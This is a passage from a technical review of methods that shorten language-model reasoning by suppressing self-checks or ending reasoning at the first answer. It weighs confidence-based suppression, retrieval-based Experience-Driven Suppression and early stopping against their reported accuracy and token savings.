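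If a model ends a paragraph every 50 tokens and each probe uses 10 tokens, a 3,406-token response needs about 68 probes, or 680 tokens. This would reduce the saving on AMC 2023 from 42% to 30%. On GPQA Diamond, R1-Distill-Llama-8B saved 875 tokens per question, and probes at the same rate would use more than that. Running the probes in parallel shortens the wait but still occupies the hardware. The main generation must either pause for each result or continue for a few tokens with an outdated *p*.

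Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that DEER took longer than uninterrupted reasoning on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 14B counterpart. On Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, it generated about 31% more tokens, including its tentative answers. DEER probes at words such as "Wait", while CGRS probes at paragraph breaks, so CGRS may not have the same overhead.

### When the model is confident and wrong

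Confidence is a useful guide only if wrong results usually come with low confidence. Min and colleagues tested this on five models and five benchmarks. They requested a tentative answer after every step of completed traces and found the first answer whose tokens had a geometric mean probability above 0.95. On average, 44% of these answers were wrong. The share ranged from 28% on MATH500 to 61% on AIME 2025, so confidence was least reliable on hard problems, where errors are most common.

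In 42% of the wrong cases, the model later finished with the right answer. Multiplying the two averages suggests that stopping at the first confident answer would make about 19 in 100 rollouts end with a wrong answer instead of the right one.

Suppression should do less damage, because the model continues reasoning. It can correct an error without writing "Wait", some reflection words are not blocked, and a later probe may reduce *p*. But corrections usually begin with the blocked words. If nothing in the text challenges a wrong answer, the model may stay certain of it, so suppression continues. CGRS also starts earlier than the 0.95 rule. If the model gives each answer token a probability of 0.95 and the remaining 0.05 to one alternative, *p* is already 0.83.

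Confidence is still somewhat informative. Min and colleagues' own stopping method combines a test for repetitive steps with checks on the tentative answer. When they removed its confidence requirement, average accuracy on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell by 6.5 points.

Confidence is a more reliable signal for some models and tasks than for others. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models are overconfident in their tentative answers, and that stopping on confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy of the DEER variants it compared. In *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026), the same threshold of 0.95 removed about half the tokens in two sets of tests but 2.5% in a third. Both results concern stopping rather than suppressing checks, but they are evidence against using a δ of 0.9 everywhere, as CGRS does. In the CGRS experiment, the two largest average losses were on Qwen3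 models (4B and 32B), although the 8B and 14B versions gained slightly.

How confidence changes over a trace may be more informative than its latest value. According to *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), confidence settles at a high level early in correct traces and keeps fluctuating in incorrect ones. A sudden high score is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than a steadily high one, but CGRS uses only the most recent probe.

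Even steady confidence can be misleading. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes models that take a shortcut to an answer, become confident almost at once and use the rest of the trace to justify it. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 100 traces on Countdown, an arithmetic task. Flawed reasoning appeared in 37% of the 83 traces where confidence came too early, but in only 2 of the 17 where it built up gradually. Seventeen traces is a very small sample, though the difference held at every cut-off tried. In traces with premature confidence, CGRS would suppress checks from near the beginning, when the model has done little reasoning to support its answer.

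### Hesitation about whether to check

In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (June 2025), Liu, Shen and colleagues propose removing "Wait" only when the model gives it a low probability, which requires no probe. They target "self-affirmation reflections", which affirm what the trace already contains and largely correspond to confirmatory rechecks. Most of the rechecks that Long and colleagues audited were confirmatory, so even an imprecise filter will mostly remove checks that would have changed nothing.

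To study these reflections, Liu and colleagues had R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solve 500 problems from the MATH training set. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, identified the reflections and labelled which ones affirmed earlier content. Its accuracy was 80.6% against human labels for 20 problems. It had the most trouble with steps that repeat a conclusion without a phrase such as "that's correct". The method doesn't need this labeller during generation, but the labeller's errors make the patterns the method relies on less clear.

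The researchers then returned to the start of 20 sampled reflections of each type and made the model continue from each of its eight most likely next words. The continuations mostly led to more checking when the original reflection was not self-affirming. When it was self-affirming, some continuations checked and others moved on with the solution. The model also gave the opening words of self-affirming reflections a lower probability on average. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model could often either check or proceed at these points, so a small intervention is enough to make it proceed.

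One of the paper's illustrations shows that a check can be necessary even when most rollouts skip it. The problem asks how many ways 3 mathematics books and 5 English books can stand on a shelf if each subject stays together. At one "Wait", three of four repeated rollouts skip the check and give the wrong answer, 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320. The correct answer is 2 × 3! × 5! = 1,440, because the two blocks can stand in only two orders. The fourth rollout writes "Wait" and returns to the model's first approach. In the original trace, the same words introduced the claim that the mathematics block has six possible starting positions, which led to the wrong answer. Just before that, the model had correctly treated the books as two blocks, so a careful comparison of the two approaches would have exposed the error.

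The intervention sets the probability of "Wait" or "wait" to zero if it is below a threshold. In the earlier example where "So" had a probability of 55%, "Wait" 33% and "Then" 12%, a threshold of 0.3 would change nothing, while a threshold of 0.5 would remove "Wait". Liu and colleagues argue that thresholds up to 0.3 remove self-affirming reflections with little effect on other reflections, though the two groups overlap.

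They report token reductions of 8.4–18.7%, but those figures come from thresholds of 0.7 or 0.9. The averages below cover AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH500 and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

| Model | Tokens saved at 0.3 | Accuracy change at 0.3 (points) | Threshold for the reported saving | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.5% | +0.3 | 0.9 | 18.7% | −0.7 |
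| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.7% | +1.5 | 0.7 | 14.3% | +0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.6% | +0.7 | 0.7 | 11.1% | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.6% | 0.0 | 0.7 | 9.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.7% | −0.2 | 0.9 | 8.4% | −0.6 |

At the threshold the analysis supports, the savings are small and accuracy is essentially unchanged. At a threshold of 0.9, the rule deletes "Wait" unless the model is almost certain to write it, which nearly bans the word. Accuracy on AIME 2024 then fell for all five models, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Each drop is within the noise for 30 problems, but a drop in all five models suggests that the rule does lower accuracy on hard problems. The reported savings also use a threshold of 0.7 for three models and 0.9 for the other two, and the published results do not show that Liu and colleagues chose these thresholds on separate problems.

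Outside mathematics, the effect was less regular. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 0.3 shortened QwQ-32B's responses by 5% and raised accuracy from 62.7% to 64.9%. At a threshold of 0.9, all three distilled models wrote longer responses than they did without intervention.

### Where the two signals disagree

CGRS and the hesitation rule can give opposite results at the same point in a trace:

| | "Wait" has a low probability | "Wait" has a high probability |
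|---|---|---|
| **High certainty about the answer** | Both tend to suppress the check | Only CGRS tends to suppress it |
| **Low certainty about the answer** | Only the hesitation rule suppresses it | Neither suppresses it |

The hesitation rule is riskier when the answer is uncertain, because it may remove a necessary check. The risk with CGRS is greater when the model is confident but still very likely to start a check, since this may reflect a problem that isn't apparent from the tentative answer.

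CGRS should handle repetitive loops better than a rule that removes only improbable words. Liu and colleagues observed that when a model gets stuck confirming the same result, each repetition makes the opening word more probable, so such a rule becomes less effective as the loop continues. CGRS would keep suppressing checks, because the answer hardly changes in a loop and the model's certainty about it is therefore likely to be high.

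CGRS saved 30.5% of tokens on QwQ-32B, compared with 9.1% for the hesitation rule, but much of that gap may come from their different word lists. When Liu and colleagues added "alternatively" and "but" to their hesitation rule and set the threshold to 0.5, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B used 31% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 64.6% instead of 64.9%. The hesitation rule also requires no hidden computation for probing.

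### Using a smaller model as the guide

Luo and Chen's method, from October 2026, takes its signal from a second model. While Qwen3-32B writes its trace, the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B processes the same text twice, once with an instruction to go straight to the answer and once with an instruction to double-check everything. The program then changes the large model's logits:

*z* = *z*(large) + α · (*z*(brief) − *z*(verbose))

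With α = 5 and a temperature of 0.6, this multiplies each token's relative probability by the ratio of the two small-model probabilities raised to the power 5 / 0.6 = 8.3. If "But" is 80% as likely under the brief instruction as under the verbose one, its weight falls to 0.8^8.3, or about 16% of what it was. The two instructions lead to similar predictions in the middle of a derivation, so little changes there. The predictions diverge once the trace contains an answer, and most of the shortening happens then.

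The method removed 31% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning tokens across seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.9%, which Luo and Chen treat as no loss. Accuracy did not change on AIME 2025, where the word ban had lowered it by 14.4 points. These results support the main lesson of the CGRS dose test on a larger set of problems, that the same kind of word can be useful before an answer and mostly redundant after it. However, the small model cannot reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by 2.4 points. Running this 0.6-billion-weight model twice for every token adds roughly 4% to the large model's computation.

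The method also worked on newer models and on a coding task. On AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, it removed 25% of the reasoning tokens of EXAONE-4.0-32B and 40% of those of Granite-4.2-30B, a 2026 model, without a loss of accuracy. In a coding agent that writes a program, runs tests and gets one chance to repair it, Qwen3-32B used 20% fewer reasoning tokens per turn, and its pass rate on the 164 problems rose by 2 percentage points. Without the intervention, the agent used its entire token budget on reasoning in 16–20% of turns and wrote no program.

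## Suppressing checks on the record of past ones

Long and colleagues introduced Experience-Driven Suppression (EDS) in February 2026 and tested it on three open models from 2025. In EDS, a program cuts a check short if similar checks in the model's earlier traces almost never changed anything. The method uses this record instead of the model's certainty about its answer, which comes from the same computation that may have gone wrong.

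### Building the pool

EDS needs a pool of labelled checks before it can intervene. The researchers collected rollouts on AIME and AMC problems from before 2023, using the same model that would later consult the pool, so that the recorded checks would match its habits. GPT-5 then went through the rollouts in three passes:

1. It read each whole rollout and copied out the sentences that begin a recheck. Its instructions excluded changes of strategy, because EDS leaves rethinks alone.
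2. It looked at each extracted sentence by itself and rejected those that did not clearly express an intention to check something.
3. It read a fixed-size window of text around each remaining sentence. It labelled the recheck "necessary" if it led to a correction and "unnecessary" if the earlier claim stayed the same. The researchers discarded unclear cases.

The resulting pool has about 10,000 episodes, roughly 70% of them unnecessary and 30% necessary.

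The same sentences provided training data for a detector that recognises the start of a recheck. Asking the model to mark its own rechecks had not worked, because the model often did not follow such instructions inside the trace. The detector is RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019 with about 125 million weights. Its training set contained 4,245 sentences, a quarter of which began a recheck. Half of the others were sentences GPT-5 had extracted and then rejected, so they are hard to distinguish from real rechecks. The detector labelled 97% of the test sentences correctly.

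That accuracy still allows many false alarms, because most sentences in a trace do not begin a recheck. Suppose that one sentence in 20 does, and that the detector classifies 97% of each kind correctly. In 1,000 sentences it would find about 48 of the 50 rechecks and raise about 28 false alarms. The real number of false alarms is probably lower, since ordinary sentences are easier to reject than the hard examples in the test. A false alarm also has no effect unless the pool then favours suppression.

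### Deciding whether to cut a check short

While the model is writing, the program follows these steps:

1. The detector reads each new sentence.
2. When the detector reports the start of a recheck, the program takes a fixed-size window of the text before it as a search query.
3. A text search called BM25 finds the 30 most similar episodes in the pool.
4. The program calculates the share of those 30 episodes with the label "unnecessary".
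5. If the share exceeds a threshold τ of 0.8, the program inserts a sentence right after the one that opened the check: "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." Otherwise the check continues.
6. After an insertion, the program ignores the detector for three steps.

The model never sees the retrieved episodes. Long and colleagues decided against showing them to it, because the model would spend tokens discussing them.

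BM25 is a ranking formula that search engines have used for decades. It scores a stored text *D* by adding up a contribution from each word *w* of the query:

score = Σ IDF(*w*) · *f* · (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* · (1 − *b* + *b* · *L* / *L*ₐᵥ))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in *D*, *L* is the length of *D*, and *L*ₐᵥ is the average length of the stored texts. The constants *k* and *b* are usually between 1.2 and 2 and about 0.75. IDF gives rare words more weight. If *n* of the *N* stored texts contain the word,

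IDF(*w*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

In a pool of 10,000 episodes, a word that occurs in 9,900 has a weight of 0.01. An abbreviation such as "lcm" (least common multiple) that occurs in 100 has a weight of 4.6, and a number that occurs in only five has a weight of 7.5. With *k* = 1.2 and a text of average length, ten occurrences of a word count only about twice as much as one.

This search is fast and good at matching mathematical symbols, but it ignores their order. "7 − 5 = 2" and "5 − 7 = 2" contain the same symbols, so they get the same score against every stored episode, although only the first is correct. BM25 can therefore find earlier checks on the same kind of calculation, but it can't determine whether the current calculation is wrong. EDS instead estimates how often a type of check leads to a correction and applies that average to the current case.

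Long and colleagues illustrate the search with a counting problem. The model has to find how many whole numbers up to 2003 share no factor with a number whose prime factors are 3, 23, 29 and 2003. It uses inclusion–exclusion, which means adding the multiples of each prime, subtracting the numbers counted twice and adding back those subtracted too often:

667 + 87 + 69 + 1 = 824
824 − 55 + 1 = 770
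2003 − 770 = 1233

By this point the model has checked the calculation line by line, writing "Correct" after nearly every line. It then begins another check of whether the answer makes sense.

The best match in the pool has the same four primes and the same totals of 824, 55, 769 and 770, so it appears to come from the same problem. It also contains a recheck that confirmed these totals, and GPT-5 had labelled that recheck unnecessary. With a match this close, the pool works almost like an answer key, so the example is weak evidence that the search would find useful matches for a new problem.

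### How the vote works

With 30 episodes and a threshold of 0.8, at least 25 must have the label "unnecessary", because 24 out of 30 is exactly 0.8 and does not exceed it. If the retrieved episodes were independent draws, the chance of reaching 25 would depend steeply on how often that type of check is unnecessary:

| Share of this type of check that is unnecessary | Chance of at least 25 votes out of 30 |
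|---|---|
| 55% | 0.1% |
| 70% (the whole pool) | 8% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 90% | 93% |

A search that returned random episodes would thus trigger suppression only about 8% of the time. The vote is a reasonable filter but not a strict one, because it can pass by 25 to 5, which means one in six of the similar checks on record corrected something.

The votes may also be less independent than this table assumes. Suppose the 30 episodes came from three problems, ten from each, and each problem's ten episodes all had the same label. Suppression would then require all three problems to be labelled "unnecessary", which has a probability of 0.7³ = 34% instead of 8%. Near-duplicates do turn up in searches, as in the counting example. Limiting the number of episodes from any one problem would reduce this effect.

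### Wording, loops and the cooldown

The inserted sentence only changes the text that the model continues from, so its wording matters. The model can still keep checking.

Long and colleagues compared strong and weak wording on a geometry problem in which the model writes that two triangles are "perhaps" similar and starts to check. Without intervention, it compares the angles and concludes that the triangles are similar. After the strong sentence quoted above, it accepts the similarity and moves on. After the weak sentence "No need to check", it writes that it will check anyway. The detector flags a new recheck, the program inserts the weak sentence again, and the model starts another check.

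The researchers found that an inserted sentence works better if it asserts that the result is right or directs the model to the next step. "No need to check" does neither, and it leaves the doubt that prompted the check unresolved. But the more effective wording is also more misleading. In the geometry example, the model had only guessed that the triangles were similar, and the inserted sentence presented this guess as established.

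Loops still occurred with strong wording, though less often. The three-step pause keeps the program from interrupting again when the model restarts a check right after an insertion. This is also a modest safeguard, because the model can then carry out the check.

### Accuracy and tokens

The researchers compared EDS with no intervention and with full suppression, which inserts the sentence at every detected recheck without consulting the pool. They ran 16 rollouts per problem on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, four on AMC 2023, and one on MATH500 and 674 problems from OlympiadBench, for a total of 2,294 rollouts per model and setting.

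| Model | Accuracy without intervention | Full suppression: accuracy change (points) | Full suppression: tokens saved | EDS: accuracy change (points) | EDS: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | −1.39 | 11.4% | +0.48 | 8.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | −2.45 | 11.0% | −0.88 | 7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | −1.70 | 12.7% | +0.57 | 8.9% |

Even full suppression saves only about an eighth of the tokens. That is close to the most that any method could save by removing only rechecks, at least with this detector and wording. EDS achieves 70–76% of that saving, or 975 tokens per response for Qwen3-8B. The detector adds less than 2% to the computation of a model of that size.

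EDS was more accurate than full suppression in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was more accurate than no intervention in six, less accurate in eight and equal in one. These results support the claim that EDS avoids most of the harm of full suppression, but not that it makes the models more accurate.

The averages also fit this reading. If the rollouts were independent, the difference between two settings would have a standard error of about 1.1 to 1.4 points, so none of the three EDS changes is distinguishable from zero. The averages count every rollout equally, so the 60 AIME problems supply 42% of the total. If each benchmark counted equally instead, the changes would be +0.9 points for Qwen3-8B, −0.8 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and +0.1 for QwQ-32B.

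Changes on individual benchmarks are larger and go in both directions. Qwen3-8B gained 3.13 points on AMC 2023, but this is only five more right answers in 160 rollouts. QwQ-32B got four fewer right answers on the same benchmark. It got 20 more right answers on AIME 2024 and 14 fewer on AIME 2025, each out of 480.

AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 provide the cleanest test of EDS because both competitions took place after the problems in the pool appeared. Across the three models, EDS gave one more right answer than no intervention in 2,880 rollouts, while full suppression gave 70 fewer. EDS still saved 6–9% of tokens. MATH500 is a less clean test because the MATH collection draws on older American competitions, including AMC and AIME, so some of its problems may also be in the pool.

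The largest token saving for EDS in the results table is 16.8%, for Qwen3-8B on MATH500, not the 20.3% at unchanged accuracy reported in the abstract. The 20.3% saving comes from full suppression on the same model and benchmark, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

The table also lists the same three AIME 2024 response lengths for QwQ-32B as for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and those lengths don't match the percentages printed beside them. The averages imply lengths of about 12,500 tokens without intervention, 10,900 with full suppression and 11,300 with EDS, which do match the percentages. The error therefore seems to be a misprint that doesn't affect the conclusions.

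### Does the record choose the right checks?

EDS loses less accuracy than full suppression, but it also suppresses less, so part of its advantage would remain even if it chose which rechecks to suppress at random. If accuracy loss rose in proportion to the tokens saved, a random method with the same savings would lose about 1.0 points on Qwen3-8B, 1.7 on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 1.2 on QwQ-32B. EDS did better than these estimates by 0.9 to 1.8 points on every model, which suggests that the record helps it choose well. But the loss may not rise in proportion, and Long and colleagues report no test with random suppression at the same rate. Versions of CGRS, the certainty-based method, with a fixed suppression probability provided a control of this kind.

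The size of the savings is further evidence that similar passages have similar labels. If the retrieved labels were like random draws from the pool, suppression would follow only 8% of detected rechecks, and EDS could hardly save 70% as much as full suppression. Many of these passages may be routine calculations that rarely go wrong, which are the method's intended target, but near-duplicates from a few problems would also have similar labels.

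The researchers also varied τ. Raising it made suppression rarer, and accuracy rose steadily until it levelled off at about 0.95. The savings shrank fastest between 0.7 and 0.9. The voting rule would produce such a drop, because for a type of check that is unnecessary 90% of the time, the chance of suppression falls from almost 100% at τ = 0.7 to 93% at 0.8 and 41% at 0.9.

This pattern is hard to reconcile with real gains in accuracy at τ = 0.8. EDS suppresses nothing at τ = 1, since no share can exceed 1. If suppression removed harmful checks, accuracy should peak at some middle value of τ, then fall as higher values let those checks return. Instead, accuracy was highest when EDS suppressed very little. Setting τ to 0.8 therefore seems to lower accuracy slightly while saving tokens. Long and colleagues explain the choice only by saying that 0.8 is above the pool's own share of 0.7.

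Suppressing checks could in principle improve accuracy, because some checks do damage. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes a trace in which the model finds the right answer, makes a small calculation error while verifying it, and then gets stuck on the resulting contradiction. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) finds that models often move away from a correct answer if they keep reasoning, and that training them to reason more briefly does not consistently reduce this harm. A method that saves tokens may therefore leave the damaging checks in place, and the EDS vote does not test for them.

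Not suppressing rethinks probably protects accuracy more than the vote does. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 800 of their own traces, which the models wrote after being told not to express doubt. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 50% to 30%, and the 32B version fell from 80% to 43.3%. Fully suppressing rechecks lowered the 7B model's accuracy on the same benchmark by only 0.83 points. The comparison is loose because fine-tuning on a few hundred traces can lower accuracy by itself, but the gap is large enough to suggest that doubts about the strategy matter more than repeated arithmetic.

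### What the labels leave out

EDS needs labels that record whether the final answer would have been worse without a check, but the labels in the pool record only whether the check changed the text.

A check may correct a number that the model never uses again, or an error that a later check would have caught anyway. Lee and colleagues found that most of the wrong steps in reasoning models' traces play no part in the final answer, so some "necessary" checks may not have been needed. If so, EDS keeps more checks than it has to. Conversely, a check that changes nothing may still make the model less likely to recheck the result later, so removing that check could just postpone it.

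The labels also do not show whether a change was an improvement. Under the instructions for the pool, GPT-5 labels a check necessary if it makes any correction, even a small arithmetic fix, and is not asked whether the new value is right. A check that replaces a right result with a wrong one would probably be labeled necessary, and its vote would favor keeping similar checks. As in the audit, a check that misses an error is labeled unnecessary, so the label does not show that the passage contained one.

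GPT-5 labelled checks from only a short window of text, which adds another source of error. A model may finish a check and find a page later that the result was wrong. If the window ends before that point, GPT-5 will label the check "unnecessary".

A direct test would have the model continue from the point of each stored check, several times with the check and several times without it. The difference in final accuracy would be the value of the check. With eight continuations of each kind and 5,000 tokens per continuation, testing 10,000 episodes would require 800 million tokens. A few hundred episodes would require far fewer tokens and would be enough to measure how closely the low-compute labels match the real effect.

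### When new problems differ from the pool

BM25 always returns 30 episodes, however poor the matches are. EDS sets no minimum similarity, so it takes a vote on unfamiliar problems just as it does on familiar ones.

The harm from poor matches depends on the composition of the pool. If poor matches behaved like random draws, the vote would pass 8% of the time with the existing pool, and the model would keep most of its checks. But in the audit of the benchmark traces, about 90% of rechecks were confirmatory. With that share in the pool, random matches would approve suppression 93% of the time, so EDS would remove nearly every check where the pool held no relevant past checks. Anyone who built a pool from easier problems would run this risk, even with the rest of the method unchanged. A simple remedy would be to set a minimum similarity score, below which the check always continues.

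However, poor matches share symbols with the query, so they are not really random. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that "p" may be a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. Steps that look alike may therefore be unrelated, and the votes from a group of irrelevant episodes could all agree.

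Their own system judges whether a step in a solution is correct, and it searches in two stages to avoid this problem. It first finds similar questions, then looks for similar steps within the solutions to those questions. It compares texts by meaning, using vectors from a language model, and shows the results to a 7B model trained to judge steps. Zhu and colleagues measured how well the system found the first wrong step in a solution. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and requires it both to locate errors and to accept correct solutions:

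| What the system retrieves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.9 |
| Similar steps only | 63.0 |
| Similar questions only | 65.0 |
| Both | 65.8 |

Retrieval also helped on problems unlike the school and standard competition problems the system trained on, raising its score by 4.4 points on OlympiadBench and by 6.4 on Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level set. Searching for similar questions helped more than searching for similar steps alone. EDS searches only by the text just before the check, so it might improve if it searched for similar questions first.

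Another advantage of the judging model is that it receives the current step as well as the retrieved ones, so it can detect that "5 − 7 = 2" is wrong even if every similar calculation on record was right. But it requires a second model about as large as the smaller ones in the EDS experiment.

Moving a pool to a different kind of task is probably riskier than moving it to a different model. Lee and colleagues compared how often different kinds of steps follow one another in traces from five models, and found that the traces grouped mainly by task. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had very similar patterns, although they come from different base models. Mathematics traces contained more chains of deduction, while science traces more often supported a complete conclusion with a second derivation. A pool from one model might therefore work reasonably well for another on mathematics, although Long and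 colleagues always built the pool from the model that used it. However, a mathematics pool contains little about the checks that matter in a science question. There appears to be no published replication of EDS and no test of it outside mathematics.

### Recording what happens without the check

Researchers have also used stored outcomes to guide agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by taking actions in software. The closest relative of EDS is a method called JitRL. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, store each past situation together with the action the agent took and a score for how well things went afterwards. Another language model assigns the scores when the task is over. In a new situation, the program retrieves similar ones and calculates an advantage for each possible action *a*, which is the average score after that action minus the average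 score after all actions. It then changes the model's logits:

*z*′(*a*) = *z*(*a*) + β · advantage(*a*)

The constant β sets how much weight the record gets relative to the model's own preference. Suppose an agent is looking for customer reviews in the administration pages of a shop, and the program retrieves ten similar situations. In six the agent clicked "Catalog", with an average score of 0.2, and in four it clicked "Marketing", with an average of 0.8. The overall average is 0.44, so the advantages are −0.24 for "Catalog" and +0.36 for "Marketing". With β = 1, the odds of choosing "Marketing" over "Catalog" increase by a factor of 1.8.

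Li and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best trade-off between raising the expected advantage and staying close to the original model. The proof takes the advantages as given, so poor estimates still lead to poor choices.

JitRL's memory records the outcomes of different actions in similar situations. The EDS pool contains only situations in which the model did check, so it can't be used to compare checking with skipping the check. EDS could be changed to store the final results of rollouts with and without the check, and to suppress the check only if skipping it had led to results at least as good.

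Such a version could also keep learning during use, but it would need a way to avoid biased records. Once a program suppresses a type of check, it no longer records what those checks would have found, so a wrong decision to suppress them would go undetected. JitRL partly addresses this by sometimes giving an untried action a bonus, which is larger when few similar situations are on record. EDS could similarly let a small random share of checks run and record their outcomes.

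With Gemini 2.5 Flash, JitRL raised the success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, from 36% to about 47%. The agent tried each task five times, so it could learn from earlier attempts at the same task. When Li and colleagues restricted it to memories from other tasks, it still beat the agent without memory on all five sites, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on GitLab to 18.6 on Reddit. A memory from another task can help if it shows where a menu leads. Mathematical problems may have less in common than tasks on the same website, so these gains don't show that an EDS pool would transfer equally well.

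In these experiments, adjusting the logits worked better than adding the same retrieved information to the prompt, by about 4 points on the administration site and 3 on Reddit. This supports keeping retrieved episodes out of the trace, as EDS does. In two text games, JitRL did best with 8 to 14 retrieved situations. Fewer gave unreliable averages, and more brought in irrelevant cases. The best number for EDS may be different, but Long and colleagues report results only for 30.

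Other work on agent memory gives mixed evidence on unfamiliar tasks. *Memento* (2025) stored past attempts at four sets of questions and retrieved the four most relevant attempts for each new question. Accuracy rose by 4.7 to 9.6 points on three other sets with different styles of question. But *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) finds that agents tend to follow whatever experience they retrieve, so they repeat old errors and misapply records that do not fit. Adding records selectively and deleting bad ones improved performance by an average of 10 points over simpler policies. EDS has no way to delete misleading episodes.

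The EDS pool does avoid one common source of error in such memories, because it holds passages and outcomes and no general rules such as "never recheck a least common multiple". *ReasoningBank* (2025) has a model judge whether its own attempt succeeded and then write down a general lesson. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, show that such lessons can make errors persist, because the agent acts on a wrong lesson and then derives the same lesson again from the result. They got better results by storing only what happened and working out advice afresh for each task.

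A developer who can retrain the model can instead use the record during training. In *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) estimate the difficulty of each past task from whether the base model succeeded and, if not, how close it came. During reinforcement learning, they penalise long reasoning heavily on easy tasks and lightly on hard ones. This shortened reasoning by 26% on average and raised accuracy by up to 5.85 points on tasks that require calling software tools. The trained model doesn't need to search the record while working, but correcting a mistake in the record requires retraining, whereas an EDS user can delete the episode.

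### Checks that bring in new information

A recheck in a mathematics trace usually repeats a calculation from the same text, but an agent working at a command line can run a test, which may give the model new information. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined such checks in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, using ten agents on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. For each attempt, they reconstructed the state of the computer when the agent first had a complete solution and ran the official test on it to determine whether the solution was already right before the agent began checking.

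The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. When a check found no problem, the solution was right only 52% of the time. Even so, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one, ranging from 14.6 to 36.5 points for individual agents. The checks may not account for all of that gain, but the agents with the highest repair rates also had the highest final accuracy.

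These figures imply that about two thirds of the first solutions were wrong and that nearly half of the checks reported an error. If each of those reports led to a change, only about 55% of the labels in a pool built from such tasks would be "unnecessary". Random matches would then almost never produce 25 votes out of 30, so EDS would suppress few checks and save little. A pool built from mathematics would be much more dangerous for these tasks, because its labels would come from problems that the model usually got right.

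The labels would also be less reliable. EDS would record an agent's check as unnecessary if it left the solution unchanged, yet about half of the solutions that passed their checks were wrong. Luo and colleagues respond to these failures by training smaller models on a stronger model's checks and repairs. On command-line tasks, this raised the success rates of three Qwen3.5 models by 10 to 17 points, far more than EDS raised or lowered accuracy on mathematics.

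## Ending the reasoning once an answer appears

A program can prevent all later checks by writing the closing marker as soon as the trace contains a candidate answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) separates the two probabilities that determine whether this lowers accuracy: *c*, the chance that the answer the model would give now is right, and *v*, the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. Stopping changes expected accuracy by *c* − *v*. When *v* is 50%, stopping raises expected accuracy if *c* is 75% and lowers it if *c* is 25%.

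### How often later reasoning changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight open reasoning models write after their first candidate answer in *First Try Matters*, using problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. They gave gpt-oss-120b each problem and the model's reasoning trace, and had it list every line that states the quantity the problem asks for. This task requires understanding the question but not solving it. Human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 extracted answers.

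The researchers count everything between two successive candidate answers as one reflection, so a single reflection can contain several rechecks and a rethink. More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, and those that corrected a wrong answer usually made up less than 2%.

Even so, the later text raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 points, because one rollout can contain several such stretches. It took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model.

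Reflections seem to be more useful as training data than at test time. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut at the first candidate answer, and two more on traces cut at the sixth. The second pair scored 4.05 points higher on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for the other 0.3.

### The price of cutting at the first answer

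To cut traces during generation, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to recognise sentences that contain a candidate answer. In the simple version, the program ends the reasoning at the first one. In the selective version, a second small classifier reads only the problem and predicts whether later reasoning is likely to repair a wrong answer. If so, the program waits for the third candidate answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

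| Benchmark | Accuracy without a cut | Always cut: change (points) | Always cut: tokens saved | Selective cut: change (points) | Selective cut: tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | −4.2 | 28.7% | −2.5 | 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | −5.8 | 23.2% | −5.0 | 21.7% |
| AMC | 93.0% | −3.0 | 36.5% | −3.6 | 34.1% |
| MATH500 | 97.4% | −3.0 | 49.4% | −1.4 | 37.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | −3.3 | 28.4% | −1.8 | 19.1% |
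| Average | 84.7% | −3.8 | 29.9% | −2.9 | 24.5% |

Accuracy on MATH500 falls by 3 points, which more than doubles the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. The average loss of 3.8 points is slightly more than later reasoning had contributed in any of the eight models. The detector may therefore sometimes stop at a sentence that only looks like an answer.

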